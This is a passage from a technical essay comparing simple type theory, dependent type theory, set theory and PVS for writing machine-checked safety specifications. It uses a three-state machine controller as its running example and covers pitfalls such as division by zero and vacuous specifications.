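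Isabelle adds type classes, which limit a type variable to types with certain operations that obey certain laws. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) gives the example of orderings. One class requires only a symbol ≤, the next requires it to be reflexive and transitive, and later ones add the laws of partial and linear orders. A single declaration then makes lists linearly ordered whenever their elements are. Isabelle also has classes for groups, rings and topological spaces. Once someone has shown that the complex numbers form a field and a Euclidean space, all the library's theorems about limits and derivatives apply to them.

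The drawback of a type class is that it describes a whole type. The set of states from which a machine can still recover is not a type, so a theorem about a type class doesn't apply to it directly. Isabelle's users handle such cases with explicit sets. For example, they define a group as a set together with an operation, and the theorems assume that the elements involved belong to the set. Paulson (2019), in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory*, shows topological spaces defined in both styles and warns that using both risks duplicate developments.

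Locales make the second style bearable. A locale is a named context with some parameters and assumptions, for example:

```
locale controlled_machine =
  fixes allowed :: "'s::finite ⇒ 'a set"
    and chance  :: "'s ⇒ 'a ⇒ 's ⇒ real"
    and c       :: "'s ⇒ 'a"
  assumes "a ∈ allowed s ⟹ (∑t ∈ UNIV. chance s a t) = 1"
    and   "c s ∈ allowed s"
```

Here `finite` is a type class and `UNIV` is the set of all values of a type. Inside the locale, every lemma can use both assumptions without repeating them. To apply the lemmas to the three-state machine and the careful controller, a user proves the assumptions once for that pair. Logically, a locale is only a predicate, so the lemmas still depend on the hypothesis, but Isabelle now does much of the bookkeeping.

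In *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple*, Bordg, Paulson and Li (2021) built a topology library on locales. Their definition of a topological space includes the condition that every open set lies inside the space. This one line spared them "dozens of trivial assumptions" in later lemmas.

### A vector's dimension as a type

Vectors of length n are the textbook example of a type that depends on a value. Harrison, in *A HOL theory of Euclidean space*, describes two common ways to represent them without such a type. One is to use a larger type, such as lists, and state the length as a condition, but then the type checker can't prevent anyone from multiplying vectors of different lengths. The other is to create a separate type for each length that a project needs, such as 16-bit and 32-bit words, and to repeat the definitions and proofs for each.

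Harrison represented the dimension by a type with that many elements. A vector in `real^N` is essentially a function from the type N to the real numbers. N is a type variable, so a theorem about `real^N` covers every dimension, and replacing N with a three-element type gives three-dimensional space. If N is infinite, the encoding treats it as if it had one element, so users can always assume that the dimension is finite. The function `dimindex` returns the dimension as an ordinary number for use in formulas, such as a sum from 1 to n.

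The type checker now lets us multiply an M × N matrix only by an N × P matrix, and gives the result the type of an M × P matrix. Since `state` is a type with three elements, we can write the careful controller's table as a matrix of type `real^state^state`. The entry for Normal and Failed in the hundredth power of this matrix is the probability that the specification limits.

This proved a solid base for a library that grew to include Brouwer's fixed point theorem and the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, as Harrison (2013) reports in *The HOL Light theory of Euclidean space*. Part of the motivation for the library was Flyspeck, the project that verified the proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres.

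In the 2019 slides, Paulson lists the limitations of representing dimensions as types. There are no vectors of length 0, since no type is empty. The real line and `real^1` are different types, so theorems about one don't automatically apply to the other. Type classes solve this second problem by letting a theorem cover any Euclidean space. The most serious limitation, which type classes don't remove, is that nobody can do induction on the dimension. The step from n to n + 1 would require quantifying over types inside a formula, which simple type theory doesn't allow.

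If a history were indexed by a type of 101 elements, the type checker would reject one with only 100 states. But the natural way to prove something about a run is by induction on the number of steps, so the length has to be an ordinary number. That's why `fail` takes the number of steps as an argument. If a proof needs the histories themselves, the usual choice is a list `h` with the side condition `length h = 101`.

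A related limit affects specifications of neural networks. In Harrison's encoding, a matrix that maps 10 inputs to 20 outputs has a different type from one that maps 20 to 5. All elements of a list must have the same type, so a list of such matrices can't represent a network with an arbitrary number of layers. The specification has to store the sizes as numbers instead and include hypotheses that they match.

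### Asserting that a type exists

Some theorems claim that there is a type with a certain property, and in simple type theory this is hard even to write down. Unruh, in *Poor man's dependent types for Isabelle/HOL*, a set of slides, gives several examples:

- For every prime p, there is a field with p elements.
- For any subspace of a Hilbert space, there is a Hilbert space isomorphic to it.
- If a component of type A is part of a larger state of type B, there is a type T for the rest of the state, so that a pair from A and T carries the same information as a member of B.

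A theorem in Isabelle can be about all types, because a type variable in it means "for every type". Isabelle has no corresponding way to write "there is a type". *With-Type* (Unruh, 2024) explains the usual workaround. To claim that some type has three elements, a user defines a type from the set {1, 2, 3} and proves that it has three elements. But this requires an explicit construction, and the claim can't be part of a larger formula. The new type also can't depend on a variable, so the workaround can't express "for every n ≥ 1 there is a type with n elements".

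Unruh's tool removes the last restriction. The user defines a set `witness n` that depends on n, and states in the theorem that if `'a` is a type that matches this set, then `'a` has n elements. The construction is still meaningful only at the top level of a theorem, because it means "for every type that matches the set" and Isabelle quantifies type variables over the whole theorem. Putting a negation in front therefore doesn't negate the claim.

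One can always state the example about fields with a set instead, namely the numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo p. But the library's theorems about fields may be stated for the type class rather than for sets. Kunčar and Popescu (2019) developed a method for converting theorems about types into theorems about sets, and Unruh's tool uses it. Kunčar and Popescu say the HOL school aims to keep the logic as simple as possible while making it expressive enough, and they acknowledge that people disagree about what is enough.

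*Foundations (2020)*, a survey of the logics behind proof assistants, explains the general complaint about simple type theory. Types are not objects in this logic, so one can prove little about all groups or all rings as objects in their own right. One also cannot define a functor, which systematically turns each structure of one kind into a structure of another.

### ALEXANDRIA

The best evidence about these limits comes from ALEXANDRIA, a project funded by the European Research Council that Paulson led at Cambridge from 2017 to 2023. *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (Paulson, 2023) describes the plan to hire mathematicians with no experience of Isabelle/HOL, have them formalize increasingly advanced material, and record the obstacles.

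In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) admits that he expected to reach the limits of what could be formalised in higher-order logic. Much of Isabelle's analysis library identified topological spaces with types, the algebra library was old, and several colleagues thought higher-order logic inadequate for serious mathematics. Field extensions were a particular worry. A field extension can add a new root of some polynomial to a field, as when adding i to the real numbers gives the complex numbers. Yet early in the project, Paulo Emílio de Vilhena and Martin Baillon proved that every field has an algebraically closed extension, one in which every non-constant polynomial has a root. Their proof uses an infinite series of field extensions, and no proof assistant had checked the theorem before.

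The project went on to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, and never had to abandon a development part way through. Most of the difficulties came from errors and gaps in the published proofs. One paper multiplied some probabilities because they were "clearly independent", although the multiplication rule is the definition of independence. Almost everything could be formalised in higher-order logic without extending it. The few exceptions were theorems that mention ZF set theory, for which the team added the ZF axioms.

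Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, posed the hardest challenge in a 2020 blog post, where he asked whether Isabelle/HOL could even define schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. Roughly, a scheme is a space in which every open region U has its own ring of functions F(U), and each point has a neighbourhood built from a ring in a standard way. The ring depends on the region just as the allowed actions depend on the state, and a Lean user would naturally make F(U) a type.

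Bordg and colleagues used the solution from the controller example, making F a function from regions to subsets of a single type, just as `allowed` is a function from states to sets of actions. Other functions give the addition, multiplication, zero and one of each ring. A locale collects these functions and their laws, and further locales build on it to define schemes. To test the definitions, the team proved that an affine scheme, the simplest kind, is a scheme. Buzzard's group had already proved this in Lean.

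The development took 7,300 lines, including some commutative algebra and a partly rebuilt topology library. Locales have no convenient way to bundle parameters, so the predicate for a map between two such families of rings takes 17 arguments. The definition of a scheme requires that around each point there is *some* ring with the right properties, but a formula can't quantify over the type of the ring's elements. The team therefore added a parameter to the definition only to fix that type. *The category of schemes*, a page of documentation for Lean's library, shows a definition that states the condition directly, as "for some R : CommRing".

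Isabelle could not confirm that the definitions were the intended ones, either. A reviewer of the article found an easily corrected mistake in the translation of one definition.

Buzzard's group found that two rings that mathematicians treat as equal were not equal in Lean, and Paulson says the group had to discard its first definition of schemes because of how equality works there. Bordg and colleagues think their work went more smoothly. But they started later and used a different textbook definition, which avoided one of the difficulties, so the comparison is weak evidence about the logics themselves.

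According to Paulson, advocates of dependent types stopped saying that mathematics is impossible without dependent types and began saying that dependent types give nicer proofs, which he says they never showed. Paulson is on the other side of this debate, but he acknowledges the "enormous progress" of Lean's users, whose work in the same years supports the advocates' case. The most striking example was the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which verified a new theorem by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze in about a year and a half.

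They can also point out that defining schemes is only the start. Lean's library also treats all schemes and the maps between them as a single object, a category, and *Foundations* describes this kind of construction as awkward in simple type theory. ALEXANDRIA refuted the claim that higher-order logic can't express such mathematics, but it did not measure how much extra work the missing types cause. Nobody seems to have measured this for a large project.

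*Subtyping in DHOL* (Rothgang and Rabe, 2025) may offer a middle way. It extends a dependently typed version of higher-order logic so that "a controller that picks only allowed actions" could be a type even when `allowed` is a variable. Type checking is then undecidable, as it is in PVS, but a translation turns every problem into one in ordinary higher-order logic, which existing automatic provers can work on.

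## Specifications in dependent type theory

In dependent type theory, "an action allowed in state s" is a type, even when s is a variable. The rule that a controller picks only allowed actions can therefore be part of the controller's type, and the length of a history can be part of the history's type. However, the type checker must then check whether two such types are the same, and it rejects some pairs that any mathematician would call equal.

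### Types that contain values

As Lean's *Programming with Dependent Types* explains, programs can compute types and types can contain programs. Specifications mostly need three constructions:

- A dependent function type, written `(s : State) → Action s` in Lean and with the letter Π in textbooks, contains functions whose result type varies with the argument. It corresponds to the dependent product in set theory.
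- A dependent pair type, written with Σ, contains pairs in which the type of the second component depends on the first. A log entry that records a state and an action allowed in that state would have such a type.
- An inductive family defines a whole collection of types at once, one for each value of an index, by listing the ways to construct their elements.

### The three-state machine in Lean

An inductive family can encode the table of allowed actions directly:

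```
inductive State where
  | normal | strained | failed

inductive Action : State → Type where
  | runNormal   : Action .normal
  | runStrained : Action .strained
  | cool        : Action .strained
  | off         : Action .failed

abbrev Controller := (s : State) → Action s

def careful : Controller
  | .normal   => .runNormal
  | .strained => .cool
  | .failed   => .off
```

The four constructors of `Action` match the four rows of the table in the first section. Running has two constructors because a term has only one type, so a single constant `run` couldn't belong to both `Action .normal` and `Action .strained`.

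If someone changes `careful` so that it cools in Normal, Lean reports that `cool` has type `Action .strained` where it expected `Action .normal`. Leaving out the line for Failed is also an error. The rest of the specification is:

```
def chance : (s : State) → Action s → State → ℚ
  | .normal,   .runNormal,   .strained => 1/100
  | .normal,   .runNormal,   .normal   => 99/100
  | .strained, .runStrained, .failed   => 1/10
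  | .strained, .runStrained, .strained => 9/10
  | .strained, .cool,        .failed   => 1/1000
  | .strained, .cool,        .normal   => 999/1000
  | .failed,   .off,         .failed   => 1
  | _, _, _ => 0

def fail (c : Controller) : Nat → State → ℚ
  | 0,     .failed => 1
  | 0,     _       => 0
  | k + 1, s => chance s (c s) .normal   * fail c k .normal
              + chance s (c s) .strained * fail c k .strained
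              + chance s (c s) .failed   * fail c k .failed

def Safe (c : Controller) : Prop := fail c 100 .normal ≤ 1/1000
```

The last line of `chance` covers only transitions that never happen, such as going straight from Normal to Failed. It can't assign a number to cooling in Normal, because there is no such action to pass to the function. The Isabelle/HOL specification needed the condition `admissible` to exclude the controller that always cools. That controller can't be defined in Lean, so `Safe` needs no extra condition.

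The lemmas are also shorter. "A failed machine stays failed" is now `fail c k .failed = 1` for every controller `c`, with no hypothesis. The proof is by cases on `c .failed`, whose only possible value is `off`. A supervisor that follows one controller in Strained and another elsewhere is a controller if its definition type-checks.

Lean still accepts other mistakes, such as writing 1/100 and 99/100 in place of 1/10 and 9/10. A subtler problem is that types can be empty in this logic. If someone forgets `off`, both in the list of actions and in the table, then `Action .failed` has no elements, so there are no controllers. Lean accepts the definitions, and any theorem that begins "every controller" becomes trivially true. The mistyped equals sign in the set-theoretic version had the same effect.

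*CertRL* (2020), a Rocq library for reinforcement learning (training by reward), applies this encoding to all finite MDPs. It requires each state s to have a *nonempty* finite type A(s) of available actions, and defines a policy as a dependent function that picks an element of A(s) for each s. A probability distribution is a list of outcomes packaged with a proof that their probabilities add up to 1, so changing one number in a row of the table without adjusting the others would be an error. *CertRL* also proves that value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy, converges to the optimum. *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions* (2016) lets both the states and the available actions vary from step to step, and provides a general planning algorithm with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

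### Propositions, proofs and universes

`Safe careful` has type `Prop`, the type of propositions. In Lean and Rocq, a proposition is itself a type, and a proof is a term of that type. Altenkirch (2023), in *Should Type Theory Replace Set Theory as the Foundation of Mathematics?*, explains this in terms of what counts as evidence for a proposition. Evidence for "P implies Q" is a function that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q. Evidence for "every s satisfies P(s)" is a dependent function that takes s and returns evidence for P(s). A false proposition is an empty type. The kernel can therefore check a proof of `Safe careful` the same way it checks that `careful` is a controller.

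According to Paulson's *Why not just use Lean?*, de Bruijn noticed fifty years ago that treating proofs as ordinary data causes a problem. If division takes a third argument, a proof that the denominator isn't zero, then the value of x/y could depend on which proof we supply. Lean avoids this with proof irrelevance, which makes any two proofs of the same proposition interchangeable. Rocq doesn't build this rule into `Prop`, but it has a separate sort, `SProp`, that obeys it. With few exceptions, Lean also prevents programs from extracting data from a proof, so a proof that a safe controller exists doesn't by itself provide a controller to run.

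Types also have types. `State` has type `Type`, but Jean-Yves Girard showed, with an argument resembling Russell's paradox, that the logic would be inconsistent if `Type` had type `Type`. Lean and Rocq instead have an infinite sequence of universes, in which `Type 0` (the full name of `Type`) has type `Type 1`, and so on. In Rocq, anything in one universe also belongs to the next, whereas Lean users have to lift it explicitly.

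The universes let us treat machines in general as objects:

```
structure Machine where
  State  : Type
  Action : State → Type
  chance : (s : State) → Action s → State → ℚ

abbrev ControllerOf (M : Machine) := (s : M.State) → M.Action s
```

`Machine` contains types from `Type 0`, so it is in `Type 1`. `ControllerOf M` works for every machine `M`, whereas the Isabelle type `controller` worked for only one. We can also write "there is a machine such that …", where the state type varies with the machine, which we can't express directly in simple type theory. Such a statement is still an ordinary `Prop`, because propositions may refer to types from any universe.

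### Histories of length n + 1 and 1 + n

The type of a history can include the number of states in it:

```
inductive History : Nat → Type where
  | nil  : History 0
  | cons : State → History n → History (n + 1)
```

A run of 100 steps has type `History 101`, and Lean rejects a history of 100 states in its place. This helps most when two sequences have to match. A run has one more state than it has actions, and Lean's ordinary function for pairing two lists silently drops the extra element. The textbook *Functional Programming in Lean* defines a version for lists with a length in their type, which accepts only two lists of the same length and so would expose the mismatch. However, if someone writes `History 100` in the specification by mistake, Lean accepts a specification about 99 steps.

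The difficulties begin when the length is a variable. Lean defines addition with two rules:

- a + 0 is a
- a + (b + 1) is (a + b) + 1

Lean compares two types by applying rules like these and checking whether the results match. If they do, the types are definitionally equal, and a term of one is also a term of the other. `History (100 + 1)` and `History (1 + 100)` are the same type because both lengths compute to 101.

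With a variable n in place of 100, the length n + 1 already has the form that `cons` produces. But Lean can apply a rule to 1 + n only if n is 0 or has the form b + 1. A variable has neither form, so the computation stops, and `History (1 + n)` and `History (n + 1)` are different types.

The equation 1 + n = n + 1 is still a theorem, and the proof is a short induction. For n = 0, both sides compute to 1. For n = b + 1, the left side computes to (1 + b) + 1, and the induction hypothesis lets us replace 1 + b with b + 1, which gives the right side. This is a propositional equality, one that somebody has to prove. To use it on a history, we transport the history along the proof:

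```
def relabel (h : History (1 + n)) : History (n + 1) :=
  Nat.add_comm 1 n ▸ h
```

The triangle takes a proof that two things are equal and replaces one with the other in the type of `h`. The states in the history don't change, but the result is a different term in Lean. We can't even write `relabel h = h`, because the two sides have different types. If we know that `h` ends in Failed, we need another lemma to conclude that `relabel h` does too, and one more for each other property the proof uses.

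Small choices determine whether any of this is necessary. Suppose we write a function that joins a history of length m to one of length n, working through the first history state by state. If we declare the result type as `History (m + n)`, Lean rejects both cases of the obvious definition. If we declare it as `History (n + m)`, Lean accepts both without any proofs. In Rocq, m + n is the convenient order because addition works through its first argument instead of its second. Lean's textbook notes that once a function appears in a type, the way it computes becomes part of its interface. Replacing it with an equivalent but faster function may therefore break specifications that used to type-check.

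Even simple laws can be hard to state. Joining three histories gives the same states in the same order however we group them, but one grouping has length (i + j) + k and the other i + (j + k), so an equation between them is a type error. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, describe the same obstacle for graded rings, such as polynomials sorted by degree. Multiplying elements of degrees i and j gives one of degree i + j, so the associative law for multiplication also fails to type-check.

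As a workaround, Miller (2025) advises Lean users never to apply the triangle to such lists, and instead to define one function that only changes the length. Lean can often prove the equation between the lengths automatically, and the lemmas about that function can be reused everywhere.

### Why comparing types is expensive

Lean does not accept every provable equation between types. Early versions of dependent type theory did, which was simpler, but a type checker would then have to find the proofs, and no algorithm can do so in general. According to Paulson, most researchers gave up such equations in types around 1990 to make type checking decidable.

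Even the restricted version can be slow. Every time a proof applies a function, the checker compares the argument's type with the type the function expects, which may require running the programs inside both types. Comparing 1 + 4 with 3 + 2 is quick, but if the length of a history comes from a function that calculates a planning horizon from a configuration, the checker may have to run that function and everything it calls. Lean first looks for a shortcut, such as finding that both types contain the same expression, and computes only if there is none. Its algorithm also misses some equalities. According to Lean's reference manual, definitional equality isn't transitive, so Lean may accept that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C.

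Jason Gross, who was writing a thesis on slow proof assistants, reported in the mailing-list discussion *Why dependent type theory?* that many performance problems in Rocq came from using or misusing dependent types. The only reasons Gross could think of for using them were "it's fun" and "lots of people do it". When a contribution to Mathlib has to raise Lean's default limits on computation, reviewers treat this as a sign that something is wrong.

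### Quotients and "setoid hell"

A specification often has to treat different objects as the same. Suppose two redundant sensors monitor the machine, and each has its own code for "Normal". The specification shouldn't depend on which code arrives. A quotient type has the same elements as the original type but treats related elements as equal.

Lean has quotient types. To define a function on the quotient, we supply a function f on the original codes and a proof that f gives equal results for related codes. In the quotient, nothing in the logic can distinguish the two codes for Normal. Real numbers can be built the same way from sequences of rationals, where two sequences represent the same number if their difference converges to zero.

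Rocq has no built-in quotient types, so its users often work with setoids. A setoid is a type together with an equivalence relation, where related elements are treated as the same. This leads to what Rocq users call "setoid hell". Since the relation isn't equality, the automation for equality doesn't apply, and we can't replace an element with a related one inside a formula until we've proved that every function in the formula respects the relation.

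Paulson contrasts this with L. S. Jutting's 1970s dissertation, which formalised a textbook on the real numbers in AUTOMATH and handled equivalence classes without difficulty. In set theory and in simple type theory, a quotient is just the set of equivalence classes. Lean's developers object that such classes don't compute. They want 5 + 8 = 13 to hold for integers by calculation, without a separate proof. Lean's kernel therefore has a rule that evaluates a function lifted to a quotient by applying the original function to a representative of the class. In a discussion among Lean users, Utensil Song (2020) pointed out that Rocq has no such rule.

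Sometimes we can avoid quotients by choosing one representative from each class. For example, we can represent an integer as a pair of natural numbers, at least one of which is 0, that stands for their difference. Each integer then has exactly one pair. For the sensors, translating both codes into one before they reach the controller would be enough.

### Univalence

Two teams may also describe the same machine with different types. For example, one team might call the states Normal, Strained and Failed, while another numbers them 0, 1 and 2. If the second team has proved a theorem about its model, the first would like to use that theorem.

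Homotopy type theory, a newer form of dependent type theory, includes the univalence axiom. Roughly, this axiom makes two types equal whenever we can pair off their elements with none left over. A similar result follows for structures such as `Machine`. If a correspondence matches the states, the actions and all the probabilities, the two machines are equal, and every theorem about one transfers to the other. The correspondence must preserve the whole structure. Altenkirch points out that the integers and the natural numbers are equal as bare types, because both are countably infinite, but not once addition is included. In Lean, by contrast, users have to prove that the correspondence preserves each property they want to transfer.

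Univalence makes equality more complicated. Three states can be matched with themselves in six ways, so under univalence there are six different proofs that `State` equals itself. Transporting Normal along the proof that swaps Normal and Strained gives Strained, while transporting it along the proof that leaves every state alone gives Normal. Lean's proof irrelevance makes all proofs of the same equality interchangeable, so Normal would equal Strained. Adding univalence to Lean would therefore make its logic inconsistent.

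Univalence doesn't solve the problem with lengths either, because using the equalities it adds between types still requires a transport. *Computing Cohomology Rings in Cubical Agda* (2022) reports that graded rings caused the same trouble in Cubical Agda, which supports univalence, as in Lean, and calls it "transport hell". The axiom also seems less useful for safety specifications than it first looks, because engineers usually replace a world model with a more detailed one, and the states of a four-state machine don't correspond one-to-one to those of a three-state machine.

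### Do dependent types help?

Paulson spent several years on Martin-Löf type theory, an early dependent type theory, and the first version of Isabelle implemented it. Most of that work was lost when the field switched to the weaker notion of equality. Paulson says quite a few people have told him that "the secret of dependent types is knowing when not to use them". He also says that both Mathlib and Mathematical Components, a large Rocq library, discourage dependent types.

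Mathlib's published values and review criteria contain no rule against dependent types, but its contributors do avoid types like `History`. Lean's textbook says that idiomatic Lean code seldom uses indexed families. In *Anti-patterns in Lean* (Weber 2024), a discussion among Lean users, Jireh Loreaux warned against "over-typing", which means demanding too much information when someone uses a function. Loreaux recommended functions that accept any input, with the conditions moved into the theorems about them, which is how Isabelle users already work.

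Gusakov and colleagues describe how several of Mathlib's definitions moved in this direction. Mathlib's graph theory began around 2020 with graphs whose vertices form a type. Proofs about graphs often involve deleting vertices or contracting edges, which merges the two ends of an edge into one vertex. Each such step created a graph on a new type and required conversions between the types. A definition added in 2025 instead makes the vertices a set inside a larger, fixed type. Users now have to prove that vertices belong to the set, which automation doesn't always do, but Gusakov and colleagues think the benefits outweigh this extra work. They note that the new definition resembles one from 1994 for higher-order logic.

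However, Mathlib still uses dependent types everywhere. The type of a matrix includes the types that index its rows and columns, and its definition of a scheme refers to a ring that varies from point to point. Types seem to cause little trouble when they depend on something that stays fixed throughout a proof, and a lot when they depend on something that the proof keeps changing, such as a length or a set of vertices. By that standard, `Action s` is a good use of dependent types, at least for a machine with a few named states. `History` would be better as a subtype, which packages an ordinary list with a proof about it:

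```
def History (n : Nat) := { h : List State // h.length = n }
```

The type still depends on n, but converting a history from length 1 + n to n + 1 now changes only the proof. We can also state that two histories contain the same list of states even if their types differ. Mathematical Components defines its fixed-length tuples in much the same way, although the types of its matrices include their dimensions.

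Defenders of dependent types argue that these types match the way mathematicians think. Corfield's *In Further Praise of Dependent Types* quotes Buzzard's remark that mathematicians use them without knowing it, and adds that they also appear in ordinary language. In "anyone who owns a gun should register it", "it" refers to the second component of a dependent pair, the gun that goes with that owner. Safety requirements often have this form, as in "whenever the controller receives a request, it must answer that request". The other foundations can express such sentences, but a dependent type stays closer to the wording.

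Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* goes further, claiming an "overwhelming consensus" among mathematicians that dependent types suit formal mathematics better than higher-order logic. It cites the success of Mathlib, which does show that dependent types are not an obstacle to large-scale work. But most mathematicians who formalise anything today started with Lean and have never tried higher-order logic, so their preference may owe as much to Lean's library and community as to its logic. Buzzard was more cautious in *Why dependent type theory?*, where he suspected that modern algebraic geometry would be hard without dependent types but said he would welcome being proved wrong. The later work on schemes in Isabelle partly proved him wrong.

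For AI safety, the more important argument may be that programs, specifications and proofs can share one language. In the talk *Lean*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), emphasises that they need no translation layer between them. The definition of `careful` above is a program that Lean can compile and run, and `Safe careful` is a statement about that same program. Isabelle/HOL also lets users define functions and prove theorems about them, but to run those functions efficiently, users export them to another programming language.

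This advantage disappears when the system is built with other software. In April 2026 the developers of the messaging app Signal and two partner organisations announced a project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. A tool has to translate such software into Lean first, and Lean's developers acknowledge that users then have to trust any assumptions the tool makes. Most AI controllers are neural networks trained with other software, so they would need translating under any foundation.

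## Undefined values and specifications that say the wrong thing

A proof establishes only the statement as written. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, give the example of a library that defines integer multiplication incorrectly. The theorem `mul x y = mul y x` would still have a valid proof, but it would establish nothing about multiplication. People come to trust a definition by proving that it has the properties everyone expects.

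When a specification says the wrong thing, the cause is often an expression with no obvious value, such as 1/0, or a condition that nothing satisfies. The foundations differ a good deal in how they treat 1/0, but less in how they treat unsatisfiable conditions.

### What is 1/0?

In the set theory that Lamport and Paulson recommend, the reciprocal function has the nonzero real numbers as its domain. The expression 1/0 is legal and has some value, but the axioms don't determine which. It might be √2, or the set of all real numbers. The statement "If x is a nonzero real number, then x · (1/x) = 1" remains true when x is 0, because the condition is false. Other set-theoretic systems specify a value. In Metamath, a function applied outside its domain returns the empty set, so 1/0 is the empty set (Mario 2015, *Adventures in Formalization 4*).

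In simple type theory, 1/0 has the type of a real number, so it must equal some real number. Isabelle/HOL and the other HOL systems define x/0 to be 0. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, points out that many laws then hold without conditions, such as (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, although x/x = 1 still requires x ≠ 0. Lean's library follows the same convention for division and much else. In a discussion among Lean users, Sébastien Gouezel mentioned the change-of-variables formula for integrals, which can be used without checking that the function has an integral, because both sides are 0 by convention if it doesn't. Isabelle, Lean and Rocq treat subtraction of natural numbers similarly, so 3 − 5 is 0.

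Paulson argues that defining division by zero is safe because, at worst, the symbol "/" stands for a well-defined operation that differs from ordinary division at zero. A theorem that doesn't mention division can't be affected, even if its proof uses division. This is a good answer for a mathematician who divides in the middle of an argument, but it is less reassuring for specifications, where the statement itself may contain division and the reader has to remember what the symbol means. Some Lean users are uneasy too. James Hanson objected to a defence of the convention, saying that mathematicians call quantities undefined "literally all the time".

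With dependent types, division can instead require a proof that the divisor isn't zero, as it does in Agda, which tries to find the proof automatically. Lean users could do the same, but it gets tedious. In a 2025 discussion, one of them suggested trying it on 1 / ((2/3) + (4/5)), where 3, 5 and the sum each need a separate proof.

### A risk ratio with a zero denominator

Suppose a company wants to replace the careful controller of the three-state machine with a faster one. It requires the new controller's failure probability to be at most twice the old one's, and it estimates the old one's from 100 test runs. The true probability is about 0.00098 per run, so there is a 91% chance that the tests contain no failures at all. The estimate is then zero:

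```
def baseline : ℚ := 0 / 100     -- failures / test runs

def AtMostDouble (c : Controller) : Prop :=
  fail c 100 .normal / baseline ≤ 2
```

Let `reckless` be the controller that runs whenever it can. It fails roughly 600 times as often as the careful controller, but Lean's simplifier proves `AtMostDouble reckless` in one step, because Lean defines anything divided by zero as 0, and 0 is at most 2. Every other controller also satisfies the specification. Isabelle/HOL would accept the same specification and the same proof.

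In Lamport and Paulson's set theory, the proof could not be completed, because no axiom determines whether the ratio is at most 2. That is the better outcome, but leaving the value open doesn't prevent every wrong conclusion. Suppose a/b means "the number y such that b · y = a". If b = 0, no y satisfies this equation when a is either controller's failure probability, so the choice operator returns the same unknown value for both. Someone could therefore prove that the reckless controller has exactly the same risk ratio as the careful one.

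If division requires a proof that the divisor isn't zero, nobody can complete the definition of `AtMostDouble`, and the company finds out that its baseline is useless. A user might still be tempted to get around this by adding the hypothesis `h : baseline ≠ 0` to the theorem and passing `h` to the division. Lean accepts that, and because the hypothesis contradicts the definition of `baseline`, the theorem is again true of every controller. But the mistake is now in a hypothesis, where a reader has a chance of seeing it.

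The simplest repair, which works in every foundation, is to write the requirement as `fail c 100 .normal ≤ 2 * baseline`. For a positive baseline, this means the same as before. For a baseline of zero, even the careful controller fails the test, so somebody will look at the data.

### Predicate subtypes in PVS

PVS puts the condition in the divisor's type and requires a separate proof that the divisor meets it. Types such as "nonzero real" are called predicate subtypes. *Subtypes for Specifications* (Rushby, Owre and Shankar, 1998) gives the example of a function `half` that accepts only even numbers. When someone writes `half(i + i + 2)`, PVS generates a proof obligation to show that i + i + 2 is twice some integer. Automatic procedures prove many such obligations. The user proves the others, possibly much later, and until then PVS marks the affected theorems as incomplete. With a divisor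 of type "nonzero real", the risk ratio would generate the obligation `baseline ≠ 0`, which is false.

When someone declares a constant or a function, PVS also generates an obligation to prove that its type has a member. One example in Rushby and Owre's article is a function that returns the minimum of a set s of natural numbers. One could declare it as returning a natural number and add the axiom that the result belongs to s and is no larger than any other member. But this axiom is contradictory when s is empty, and from a contradiction one can prove anything. If the declaration instead gives the result the type "member of s", PVS requires a proof that such a function exists, which is impossible because s may be empty.

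The remedy is to accept only nonempty sets. Defining the maximum in the same way fails too, because PVS then requires a proof that every nonempty set of natural numbers has a largest element, and infinite sets don't have one. The failed proof reveals a mistake that could easily occur in a specification that refers to the highest temperature a machine can reach.

The drawback of these checks, as Lamport and Paulson show, is that predicate subtypes restrict how one can split up a formula. PVS accepts "if the baseline isn't zero, the ratio is at most 2" as a single formula because it takes the condition into account. But if someone first defines "the ratio is at most 2" under its own name, PVS checks that definition alone, where nothing rules out a zero baseline.

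Undecidable type checking also makes certificates harder to design, because a small program can't repeat the checking unaided. The abstract of *Verifiable certificates for predicate subtyping* describes a solution that adds explicit proof terms and conversions between types, which brings the system closer to dependent type theory.

### Vacuous specifications

A specification is vacuous if it holds for a reason unrelated to how the system behaves. For example, if a typo in the table means the machine never becomes Strained, then every controller satisfies the requirement "whenever the machine is Strained, the controller cools". According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described this problem for model checkers in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it. Detection in model checking is now largely automatic, but *Bounded Loops* finds nothing comparable for the hand-written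 checks that developers put around AI agents.

Contradictory hypotheses are the clearest case. Kani, a verifier for the programming language Rust, will verify a function under the precondition `requires(false)`, which no call can meet. *KaPilot* (2026), a system in which language models write specifications for Kani, tests for this by adding a check that should fail. If verification still succeeds, the precondition was contradictory.

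To check in a proof assistant that the hypotheses are consistent, constructing an instance that satisfies them all is better than trying to derive a contradiction, because failing to find a contradiction proves little. Mizar's types and Isabelle's `typedef` require such an instance. For the three-state machine, the definition of `careful` is one.

The careful controller satisfies `AtMostDouble`, so finding a controller that meets the specification isn't enough to expose its flaw. One also needs a case that should fail. Anyone who tried to prove that the reckless controller violates `AtMostDouble` would discover that it doesn't. For the original specification, I would want to see proofs of both `Safe careful` and `¬ Safe reckless` before trusting any proof about a third controller.

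The same idea can be used to measure how strong a specification is. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification that a language model wrote for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter. The specification was much too weak, but the verifier accepted it, just as it accepted the specification "true", which requires nothing. One can compare specifications by planting small errors in the method and counting how many make verification fail. Of 33 altered versions, the weak specification exposed 36%, "true" exposed 9% and an exact specification exposed 94%.

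Finally, one can list the axioms a theorem depends on, as Lean does with `#print axioms`. If someone had assumed the contradictory axiom about minimums, it would appear in the list. Hypotheses don't appear there because they are part of the theorem's statement, and some hypotheses are unavoidable. Avigad and colleagues left part of the system they verified out of their Lean model, and their theorem assumes that this part works. Readers have to judge such an assumption themselves.

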